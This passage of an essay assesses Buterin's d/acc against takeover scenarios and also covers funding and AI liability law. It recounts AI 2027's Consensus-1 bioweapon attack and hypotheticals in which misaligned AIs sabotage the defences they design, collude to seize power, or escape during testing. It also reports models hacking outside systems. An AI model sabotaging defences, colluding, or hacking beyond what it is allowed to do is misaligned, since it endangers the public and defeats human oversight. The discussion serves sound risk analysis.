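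Both studies measure what people did with posts, not what they believed. Slaughter's team couldn't assign notes at random, so their estimate depends on how well they matched the posts. A fall in reposts isn't always good, because another misleading post that no volunteer has noticed yet might replace the one that stopped spreading.

AI could shorten the delay by writing notes in seconds, and X began letting AI systems write them in 2025. People continued to rate the notes, however, and AI can't make raters with opposing politics agree any faster. Someone could also use the same models to write false posts, and the volunteers would then face the same problem as the maintainers of open-source software.

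### Where the evidence for d/acc is strongest

In software, Garfinkel and Dafoe give a reason to expect defence to win eventually, and Microsoft has shown that a defender with enough money can find and fix flaws on a larger scale than anyone had before. The evidence for the decentralized part of d/acc is much weaker, because the volunteers are the ones falling behind. Attackers also exploited more flaws in 2026, so defenders haven't won yet even against humans, and a superintelligence might be a far harder opponent.

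Information defence comes second. Community Notes is the best working example of what Buterin wants. It has no central judge, and there is good evidence that it slows the spread of false posts. But only a minority of posts get a note, and notes reduce reposts of those by an eighth or less, which isn't enough to keep up with attack.

Biology comes last, although vaccines have saved more lives than anything else discussed here. Nobody has yet shown that air cleaning, monitoring and vaccines together could stop a fast-spreading new disease before it became widespread, and trials of clean air in real buildings have been disappointing. This ranking is bad for d/acc because a failure in biology could kill millions of people, while a false post usually does limited damage and most hacked companies recover. Biology is also the area where people would learn the most from a few large trials.

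## Would defensive technology hold against a superintelligence?

So far the attackers have been human hackers, natural viruses and people spreading false claims. A superintelligence could be far more capable than any of them, and it might arrive before the defences do. Buterin found this objection the most compelling. His critics thought his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but they expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence in another three. He answered with liability and a soft pause, but he considers both only stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He wants people to use the time gained by slowing AI down to work on defence.

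### How much time there is

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours. If the doubling continued at that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold a year and reach a full year of work (about 2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

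Mistakes in the starting figure wouldn't change this date much. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At this growth rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress.

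Whether METR's tasks resemble real work matters more. METR (2026) warns that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand jobs of that length to AI, since some jobs aren't worth automating until AI succeeds 98% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer. Models are also worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked some to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable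 Tasks* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when a panel expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047. But the superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. The later forecasts require AI to master even the hardest occupation, and AI could be dangerous long before then, for example if it could hack into any system.

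There is also some reason to think the panel's forecasts of AI progress are too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is weak evidence about the next twenty years.

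The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within three years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised the estimate to 75% in the summer. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in 2027 AI researchers would become so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI ones. They want an industry-wide pause before that happens.

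I'd put limited weight on one estimate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, and it published the study with heavy redactions. Less than three months earlier, even METR's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large. Still, it would be unwise to plan on having until 2047.

Some defences could be ready much sooner than others. A year after the first Covid vaccine was approved, over 40% of the world's people hadn't had a dose. Buildings would take longer to upgrade because ventilation equipment lasts roughly 20 years. If owners upgrade only when the old system wears out, about 5% of buildings improve each year. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to reach the 83% coverage that stopped the imaginary epidemic in the previous section.

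Software can change much faster, at least where someone can install the updates. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years around 2009. AI should greatly reduce that work, because a computer can check each proof automatically, and models are best at tasks that can be checked this way. So the objection about time is strongest against biological defence, which already had the weakest evidence.

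### Buterin's answer to AI 2027

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States is so afraid of losing to China that it doesn't slow AI development, and its leading AI company builds systems with goals nobody intended. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up running the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

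In July 2025, Buterin published a critique of the AI 2027 scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined in. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than the scenario describes, but he accepts its speed for the sake of argument. He objects that the attacker gains godlike powers while everyone else stays roughly where they are today, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

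He then goes through the ways the AI might win, starting with disease. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system would cut it by 1.5. The first column of numbers below multiplies these guesses together. The second shows the result if each measure reaches only a random half of the situations where people infect each other.

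| Measure | Reduction with full coverage | Reduction with half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Immediate testing and isolation | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Stronger immune defences | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | 2.9 times |

Buterin estimates that the measures together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. One measles case infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a 20-fold cut would stop it but a 10-fold cut wouldn't. With half coverage, the measures would stop little besides seasonal flu. He also wants machines that sequence whatever is in the air, which might reveal an attack while the pathogen was still spreading unnoticed.

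He too expects good bug finders to favour defenders against hacking in the long run. If the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking 2,400 times faster than people, can't produce secure code, he says, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario depicts. The argument is clever, but it only helps defenders if some of those copies work for them.

Buterin's proposed defence against persuasion is AI that runs on people's own devices, acts in their interests and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese phone app already checks messages for scams and rumours. Giving everyone a much better tool by 2028 would be very hard, so he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

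He doesn't expect humans to win such a war cleanly, but he doesn't think they need to. An AI that already has a powerful position may not risk it on an attack that could fail. If it has a 95% chance of getting what it wants by waiting, even imperfect defences could prevent a war by lowering an attack's chance of success from 99% to 90%. They would do less to deter an AI that expected people to discover its goals and shut it down next month, since it would have little to lose by attacking.

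### Who would design the defences?

Buterin's answer depends on the second-strongest AI being on our side. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition and would also be designing the defences. If some filter or vaccine would stop a takeover, they could fail to invent it, or invent a bad version. Kokotajlo adds that they could fund many impressive d/acc projects while leaving out the ones that would work.

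Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might take off, suggested a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, the company should be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because experts always disagree about priorities, and executives who already trusted the AI would find an innocent explanation. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the test could help substantially if the whole company took it seriously. I think the test would be better at catching missing ideas than sabotaged ones. It is easy to notice that the AI left out air filters, but it might be impossible to find a weakness that a superintelligence hid in the design of one.

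Simple defences are worth building early. Engineers can already make air filters and ultraviolet lamps without advice from any AI, and they can do so before a superintelligence exists that could sabotage them. A superintelligence might still look for a way around these defences, perhaps by designing a germ that the filters miss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, doubts that people will build defences in time, even when they could. Some chatbot users have developed delusions that the chatbot encouraged, and he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. He also notes that Covid didn't lead governments to shut down risky virus research. These examples are only about whether people will make the effort, but Buterin's plan depends on them doing so on a huge scale.

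Demski's other objection is that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any on Buterin's list. Nobody can refute this, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The objection is most persuasive when the attacker is far smarter than everyone else. If the defenders have an AI of similar ability, it can search for unlisted methods too.

The odds also depend on whether the defenders or the AI must succeed everywhere. If the defences against disease, hacking and persuasion each have a 90% chance of holding, all three hold only 73% of the time, and an intelligent attacker would concentrate on the weakest. But suppose the AI has to defeat 20 separately defended regions because any survivor could organize a counterattack. If it has a 90% chance against each, it beats all of them only 12% of the time.

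Both calculations treat the defences as independent, but twenty regions running the same software might all fail at once. Kokotajlo also thinks survival wouldn't be enough, because France might secure its power grid perfectly and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. Buterin would reply that local authorities should run physical security, so that Consensus-1 never controls all the armies, but he admits this could go either way.

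I think Buterin shows that the AI's clean victory in the scenario is far from certain. Kokotajlo partly agrees, saying he has a gut feeling that the reality would be messier. But Buterin doesn't show that defence would probably win by 2030, and he concedes that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. His argument would make survival likely only if there were a trustworthy AI close to the frontier and enough time to install what it designs. His critics' argument depends on the leading AI being misaligned but trusted anyway, and either far ahead of its rivals or able to count on their support.

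Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to 2035, in which the defences work. He predicts that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the protective AI, since nobody could do it before 2028, when the misaligned AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. The request seems fair, because a scenario has to give the order in which things happen, which a list of defences can leave out.

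### Many AIs or one far ahead

Defensive technology helps most if AI improves gradually and many developers have similarly capable systems. Defenders can then use AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and early attacks by weaker systems give people a chance to fix the defenses that failed. If the attacker is a single system far ahead of the rest, the defenders' best tools either come from that system or are too outdated to stop it.

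The faster AI improves, the smaller the lead that defence can withstand. At the rate METR currently measures, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long, which might be good enough for defence. But if AI starts doing the research and progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too much. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expects that aligning it would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson is less worried about a six-month lag because large physical projects take years. That seems right for factories and filters, but not for hacking, where an attack might take only a few hours.

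Having many AIs also helps only if they don't all go wrong in the same way. If five systems each had an independent 50% chance of being misaligned, there would be about a 3% chance that all five were. If one shared flaw determined the result for all of them, that chance would be 50%. Demski thinks the second case is closer to the truth because companies train their models with similar methods on similar data, and even having hundreds of companies might not fix this.

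Finnveden fears that several misaligned AIs might then cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why none of them would make a deal with humans instead. One informer could expose the plot, and humans can offer rewards through courts and contracts, while an AI planning a coup can offer its co-conspirators only its word. Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals, but thinks it less likely than not that humans would offer enough, even if doing so would save them. He also expects that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. If so, humans would have to make the deals early, while they can still check an informer's evidence.

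Buterin concludes that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is dangerous, because nobody would be left to resist if it weren't. He thinks opposing open-weight models becomes riskier for the same reason. Kokotajlo agrees on both points, but they disagree about whether defence can replace control. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. Kokotajlo wants international regulation of AGI development so that the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned.

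In practice, the two want much the same thing to happen next. Buterin writes that superintelligence would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still if it took thirty. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware but fears that military projects will obtain exemptions.

### What defences would still do about human attackers

Even if these defences would fail against a superintelligence, people will need them against each other. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, because the cult had used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine. AI could help the next group avoid that sort of mistake, but a good air filter would still remove the spores.

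Human attackers lack most of the advantages that make a superintelligence hard to stop. A terrorist can't corrupt the design of every vaccine or persuade a whole government to weaken its defenses. Most criminals will also have worse AI than the best-equipped defenders, as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But someone who controls the leading AI, such as a government or the head of a company, would pose nearly the same problem for defenders as the AI itself.

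The same defences could stop an AI that escapes human control but is only somewhat better than people at hacking or biology. The harder it is to break into a power grid or start a pandemic, the more capable an AI has to be before it can take over. That gives people more time to catch a weaker AI trying to do so.

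## Who pays for defensive technology?

A landlord who cleans the air in her building also protects people who never enter it, because her tenants can't pass on infections they don't catch. Suppose the equipment costs $1,000 a year and prevents $600 worth of illness among her tenants and $3,000 worth among everyone else. The benefits total $3,600, but if she can charge only her tenants, and they pay no more than the $600 they save, she loses at least $400 a year by installing it.

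Economists call something a public good when its supplier can't exclude people who don't pay and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Clean air partly fits this definition, and a published vaccine recipe or a repair to free software fits it almost entirely, so people have trouble earning a living by producing such recipes or repairs.

Decentralization makes defensive technology harder to fund. A company usually makes money by controlling something, such as a patent or a server, and d/acc asks builders to give that control away. Buterin admits that this gets in the way of many business models. Some companies do well with open-source products, but he notes that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing medicine are all proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less and makes teams focus on beating each other.

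Andreessen trusts markets much more. His manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and takes this as a sign of how much capitalism benefits everyone else. But the same estimate suggests that markets build too little. An inventor who keeps 2% of the benefits breaks even only if her invention is worth at least fifty times what it cost, so investors may never fund one worth twenty times its cost.

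Andreessen could fairly reply that markets already pay for a lot of defence. Companies spend roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, because a bank that gets robbed loses its own money. But markets underfund protection that mostly benefits other people, which is why Microsoft can repair its own products while the volunteers who maintain widely used free software fall behind. *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, applies the same reasoning to AI companies. They have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but the harm to the public could be far greater than the companies' own losses.

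Governments usually pay for public goods through taxes, and Buterin doesn't reject this. In his 2024 interview he guessed that several neglected defences against pandemics would need at most $5 billion of government money. But he agrees with critics that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning, and that funders tend to reward insiders and whatever sounds good. He has spent years looking for a way to pay for these projects without a central committee.

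### From quadratic funding to deep funding

Gitcoin Grants, the online scheme where Buterin tried letting people vote against projects, uses quadratic funding. For each project, the organizers take the square root of every donation, add the roots and square the total. A hundred people who give $1 each would earn the project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would earn it $100. A sponsor pays the difference between this amount and the donations, scaled down to fit the money available.

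Quadratic funding rewards projects that many people like, but it also rewards campaigning. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* describes two rounds in which 1,286 donors gave $36,657 and sponsors added $300,000, so each donated dollar directed about eight dollars of the sponsors' money. A cheat who splits $100 among a hundred fake accounts gets the same result as a hundred real supporters giving $1 each. Buterin's main complaint is that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which apps that people see every day win funding and the obscure code they depend on gets none.

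Retroactive funding pays for work that has already proved useful. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lets a group of expert "badge holders" decide who gets the money. Buterin thinks this makes popularity matter less but favors people who know the badge holders personally.

Deep funding is his attempt to avoid both problems. It has four steps:

1. The organizers draw a graph showing which projects depend on which others.
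2. Each juror gets a small random sample of questions. Each question asks which of two projects contributed more to some result, and by how much.
3. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates every share in the graph, including the ones no juror considered.
4. A formula finds the weighted mix of models that best agrees with the jurors, and the organizers divide the money accordingly.

Buterin prefers these narrow questions because people answer broad ones poorly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000.

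Suppose that three projects, A, B and C, share $100,000. The jurors make only one comparison and decide that A is twice as valuable as B. Two people submit models:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Mix (60% Model 1, 40% Model 2) | 48% | 24% | 28% |

Model 1 rates A three times as highly as B, and Model 2 rates them equally. Weighting Model 1 at 60% and Model 2 at 40% produces exactly the jurors' ratio. A therefore gets $48,000, B gets $24,000 and C gets $28,000. If A owes a fifth of its value to the free software it uses, it keeps $38,400 and passes on $9,600.

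No juror looked at C, so its $28,000 comes entirely from the models, and both could be badly wrong about it without anyone noticing. If another juror decided that A was worth six times as much as C, no mix of these two models could match both jurors' answers, and the formula would use the mix that came closest. A few human judgments can correct thousands of estimates in this way, but only if the questions cover enough of the graph and the jurors understand what they are comparing.

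### How deep funding has worked so far

The first jurors made 611 comparisons between December 2024 and March 2025. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), when two jurors compared the same pair of core Ethereum projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time about the smaller pieces of software those projects use, which vary much more in importance. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively.

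If each question has a right answer and jurors make mistakes independently, 63% agreement, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, means that each juror is right about three quarters of the time. A majority of five such jurors would be right about 90% of the time. The analysis also found little evidence that jurors judged better when they took longer, although Buterin had counted long thought about each question as one of the method's strengths.

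Getting five good jurors for every question is the hard part. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a new app he built for jurors. It opened to the public in December 2025 with publicity from Buterin, and about 20 people finished the whole process in the next three months. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation and suggested requiring projects to supply a juror before they can receive money.

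Niemerg also found that the first jurors exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer was that one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the median ratio that best reconciled all their answers was only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. His app therefore shows jurors a summary of each project and an AI's suggested answer. Jurors loved the summaries, but the suggestions are a risk because the method relies on humans to correct the AI models, and jurors who copy an AI's answer don't do that.

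In late 2025 the organizers used the best of 30 competing models to divide money among 45 software projects. They then set aside $350,000 for a round with 98 projects and replaced the contest between models with a prediction market. Traders bet on how the jurors will value each project and profit if they move the price closer to the final judgment. A project that bids up its own price should lose money if the jurors value it lower.

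The organizers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, reports only about $1,500 in trades. The previous winning model had set the starting prices, so with this little trading it could determine most of how the funding was split. A committee of three also chooses which jurors' answers count, an arrangement the organizers call a stopgap. They planned to settle the final payments after Gitcoin's next round.

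Jurors may not value obscure software more than ordinary donors do. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found a correlation of −0.13 between a project's importance in the dependency graph and the jurors' ratings. Jurors preferred major programs and technical standards to the code libraries that many projects use. Those libraries can still get money when other projects pass on a share of theirs, so their funding depends heavily on whether that step works.

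So far, all of this has involved Ethereum software. A fund for all of d/acc would have to compare, say, an air filter with a program that checks code, and would need jurors who understand both.

### Where the money has come from

Most of the money for defensive technology still comes from ordinary investors and donors. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, which backs people before they have founded a company, advertised a "def/acc" programme that offered an investment of $250,000 and didn't require applicants to have a business idea. This is a sensible way to create companies that can sell their protection, but investors who expect a profit have little reason to fund a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy.

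Vitalik Buterin's Balvi fund pays for defensive technology partly through grants, and it concentrates on airborne disease. Buterin had given a large sum in cryptocurrency to an Indian Covid charity, which returned about $100 million of it, and the fund began with that money in 2022. Buterin says several of the people it backed are now building successful businesses on open-source work.

*The Launch Sequence* mostly supplies plans and introduces their authors to funders. By January 2026, the think tank IFP reported that one of the original 16 proposals, on speeding up science with AI, had inspired a billion-dollar programme at America's National Science Foundation. Progress on the security proposals was more modest. For example, the person who proposed rewriting vulnerable open-source code had won grants to explore founding a nonprofit. IFP wants both faster science and better defence, but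 it has found money more easily for faster science.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a much bigger funder than any of these. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber defence, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. It expects to spend over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion on resilience and medical research together. According to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits under new foundation structure*, it initially gave no timetable for the $25 billion.

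Like Nielsen, Zaremba compares this work to fire safety, and he wants to help organizations that can't afford good cyber defence. But he also co-founded OpenAI, and WTOP reported that he still worked there when the foundation chose him to run the programme. A foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI has more reason to pay for air filters than for research that might show that OpenAI should stop.

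The funders are also closely connected. Zaremba and Matt Clifford, a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, both advise *The Launch Sequence*. They may well choose good projects, but deep funding was supposed to replace small circles like this one.

Balvi's initial funding and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants total roughly $230 million over several years, and other funding specifically for defence is tiny by comparison. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely on data centres and chips for AI. At that rate, they spend $230 million in about five hours and would spend Buterin's $5 billion for pandemic defences in less than five days.

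This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because it leaves out what governments spend on vaccines, what companies spend on security and what AI developers spend on safety. Air filters may also do a lot of good for much less than the price of a data centre. But donors can't replace governments. The American health department withdrew about twice these two funders' $230 million when it began winding down its mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

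### The case for resilience without d/acc

People who reject much of Buterin's picture of AI can still want more of this spending. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk and want it to become central. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them.

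*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar argument and defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI abilities that have already spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hackers could take old machines off the internet, update the others and keep backups of its records.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Buterin about how quickly AI will change the world. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but think people and organizations will determine how soon it has large effects. AI may discover drugs quickly, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and those who are happy to leave them in place, and would instead ask how to make the trials faster.

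They also have more faith in institutions, which they see as stabilizing but in need of serious reform. If a drug regulator were slow, they would try to improve it, while Buterin would also want clinics to be able to make vaccines from a public recipe.

If they are right about the pace of change, defenders have more time than Buterin's critics in the AI safety community think. But organizations that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to install defences, so the obstacles that delay AI's benefits could leave people exposed to its misuse.

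### When everything is called defensive

As more money becomes available for defensive technology, more people will describe their work as defensive. Some will run ordinary start-ups selling security software to banks, which would have bought it anyway, and others will make weapons. IFP's list of security ideas includes lamps that disinfect the air, but also AI tools for intelligence briefings and defences against small drones. An intelligence briefing can help plan an attack, and a drone defence can protect an invading army as well as a hospital.

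Buterin is wary of military technology because he doubts that anyone can pick a side and trust it to stay both good and dominant. In his 2024 interview, he described someone who starts building such technology because of the war in Ukraine and a year later sees a completely different war in Gaza.

IFP asks applicants to explain why the market won't solve their problem fast enough. That requirement should exclude most ordinary security start-ups, and arguably the drone defences too, since armies already buy them. It wouldn't exclude a dangerous project that nobody else wants to fund, so funders still have to check that the world would be safer if everyone had the technology. Clean air in schools passes both tests, but investors will rarely make much money from it.

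## Liability and a pause button for AI hardware

Another way to get defences built is to make people liable for harm they fail to prevent. A company that might have to compensate the victims of a hacked product has a reason to secure it, even without donor funding. Buterin turned to this idea in January 2025. His 2023 essay had offered nothing to slow dangerous AI beyond what he later called "vague appeals" not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. When critics told him that his defences would come too late, he considered which regulation he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

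He is wary of most regulation because legislators tend to fit it too closely to the present. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers test the most powerful AI models before releasing them, and pay for harm if they took too little care. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing one. Many critics called it a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold, but he came to think the threshold itself was the problem. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million, and companies were shifting their spending from training models to running them for longer on each question. (The $6 million left out earlier research, but a rule based on training costs would still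 have missed the model.)

Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. They take frightening risks and make mistakes, and governments normally exempt them and the companies that work closely with them from safety laws. The accidents so far suggest that companies are the more likely cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms have disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside systems, including government websites. But any national law that exempts militaries would still leave out a major source of risk, and Buterin admits that liability rules would too.

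### Who should pay for the damage

Liability lets accident victims sue whoever is responsible. Buterin likes it because courts can respond to harm after it occurs, so legislators don't have to list the dangerous models in advance. He would put much of the liability on users, since they decide what an AI does. Users who have to pay for damage will prefer tools that check with them regularly to agents that work unsupervised, so companies will have a reason to build such tools. Companies would also have less reason to protect themselves by spying on customers or refusing to serve whole countries.

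However, many users are poor or anonymous. If someone with $10,000 runs an agent that does $10 million of damage, the victim will recover almost nothing. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company can afford to pay, so developers would still want to sell products that won't get their customers sued. That seems right about businesses, but user liability won't deter a criminal who expects not to be caught. It is also hard on a user who gives an ordinary instruction and has no way to know that the agent will hack someone to carry it out.

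Deployers, who offer a model as a service, and developers, who train it, usually have more money than users. They can test a model, watch for misuse and cut people off, and liability would encourage them to do all three. Liability works badly for open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or recall. Buterin considers this manageable because he expects the most powerful models to stay closed. He describes the principle as a "tax" on control, under which companies may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it for the public's purposes. But a company can avoid this tax by giving control away. If releasing a dangerous model's weights were the cheapest way to escape lawsuits, liability would make the world less safe.

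His most unusual suggestion is to make people pay if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do great harm. This would push owners of computers and biological laboratories everywhere to secure them, which is the kind of broad defence that d/acc needs. But some old equipment can't be updated, and few owners can find flaws in software they didn't write. It would be fairer to charge only owners who ignored an available fix.

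Several people may also share the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested how mock jurors assign fault and found that they shift some of the blame from the AI to its user. Suppose a jury divides the blame for the $10 million accident equally between the user and the deployer. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $5 million from the deployer and the $10,000 the user has. The paper recommends "joint and several" liability when both were careless, so that the victim could collect all $10 million from the deployer. It concedes that this rule could slow down small AI companies. The rule would also put most of the financial pressure on deployers, though Buterin would prefer otherwise.

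### Damage too large for anyone to pay

A developer can also be too poor to pay if the accident is big enough, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that people ignore any liability beyond what they own, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains how this applies to small companies that sell AI legal advice.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $1 billion to halve a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. This would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so the spending is well worth it. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so it would save only $50 million in expected liability and would rather take the risk.

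Compulsory insurance can help. If the law made this company buy $200 billion of cover, halving the risk would cut the fair price of the policy by $1 billion, just enough to pay for the safety measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof companies take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. But insurers have to be able to tell a safe developer from a reckless one, and environmental insurers have had decades of accidents to learn from. If insurers can't tell the difference, every developer pays the same price, and insured companies may become more careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore recommends insurance as a supplement to rules about who is at fault.

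*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favors having people insure themselves against AI accidents, as they do against medical bills. It accepts that courts could make AI companies pay without proof of fault (strict liability), but notes that accident law hasn't moved that way in most areas. Insurance bought by victims would pay them quickly but do little to make developers careful, which is Buterin's main aim in supporting liability.

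The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge AI companies extra for near misses. If an accident that did $10 million of damage had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court would add $100 million to the damages. Companies would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, which matters because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The proposal depends on small accidents that resemble the large one and on courts that can estimate the odds, and both are doubtful for a superintelligence.

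### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union will soon make it easier to sue over harmful software. Its new directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers anything sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* count AI providers as manufacturers and exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for financial losses the agent causes them.

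The directive probably wouldn't cover an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests, because nobody has sold it or put it into use. Yet the most advanced systems may do the most damage at that stage. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens asked for a new liability law. One Green member wanted the law to cover testing and development too. The centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act requires companies to take certain precautions, but it doesn't give victims a right to compensation, so it can't fully replace a liability law.

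The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so victims rely on older law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that a court allowed a product liability claim against the developer of the chatbot Character.AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators in September that ordinary accident law can adapt to AI. Criminal law is harder to use, because hacking laws may require proof of intent, and a company whose agent breaks into a bank may not have intended that. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers.

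A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy tries to get around the problem of intent. It would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Both could face criminal charges. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, addresses who can pay. It would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains.

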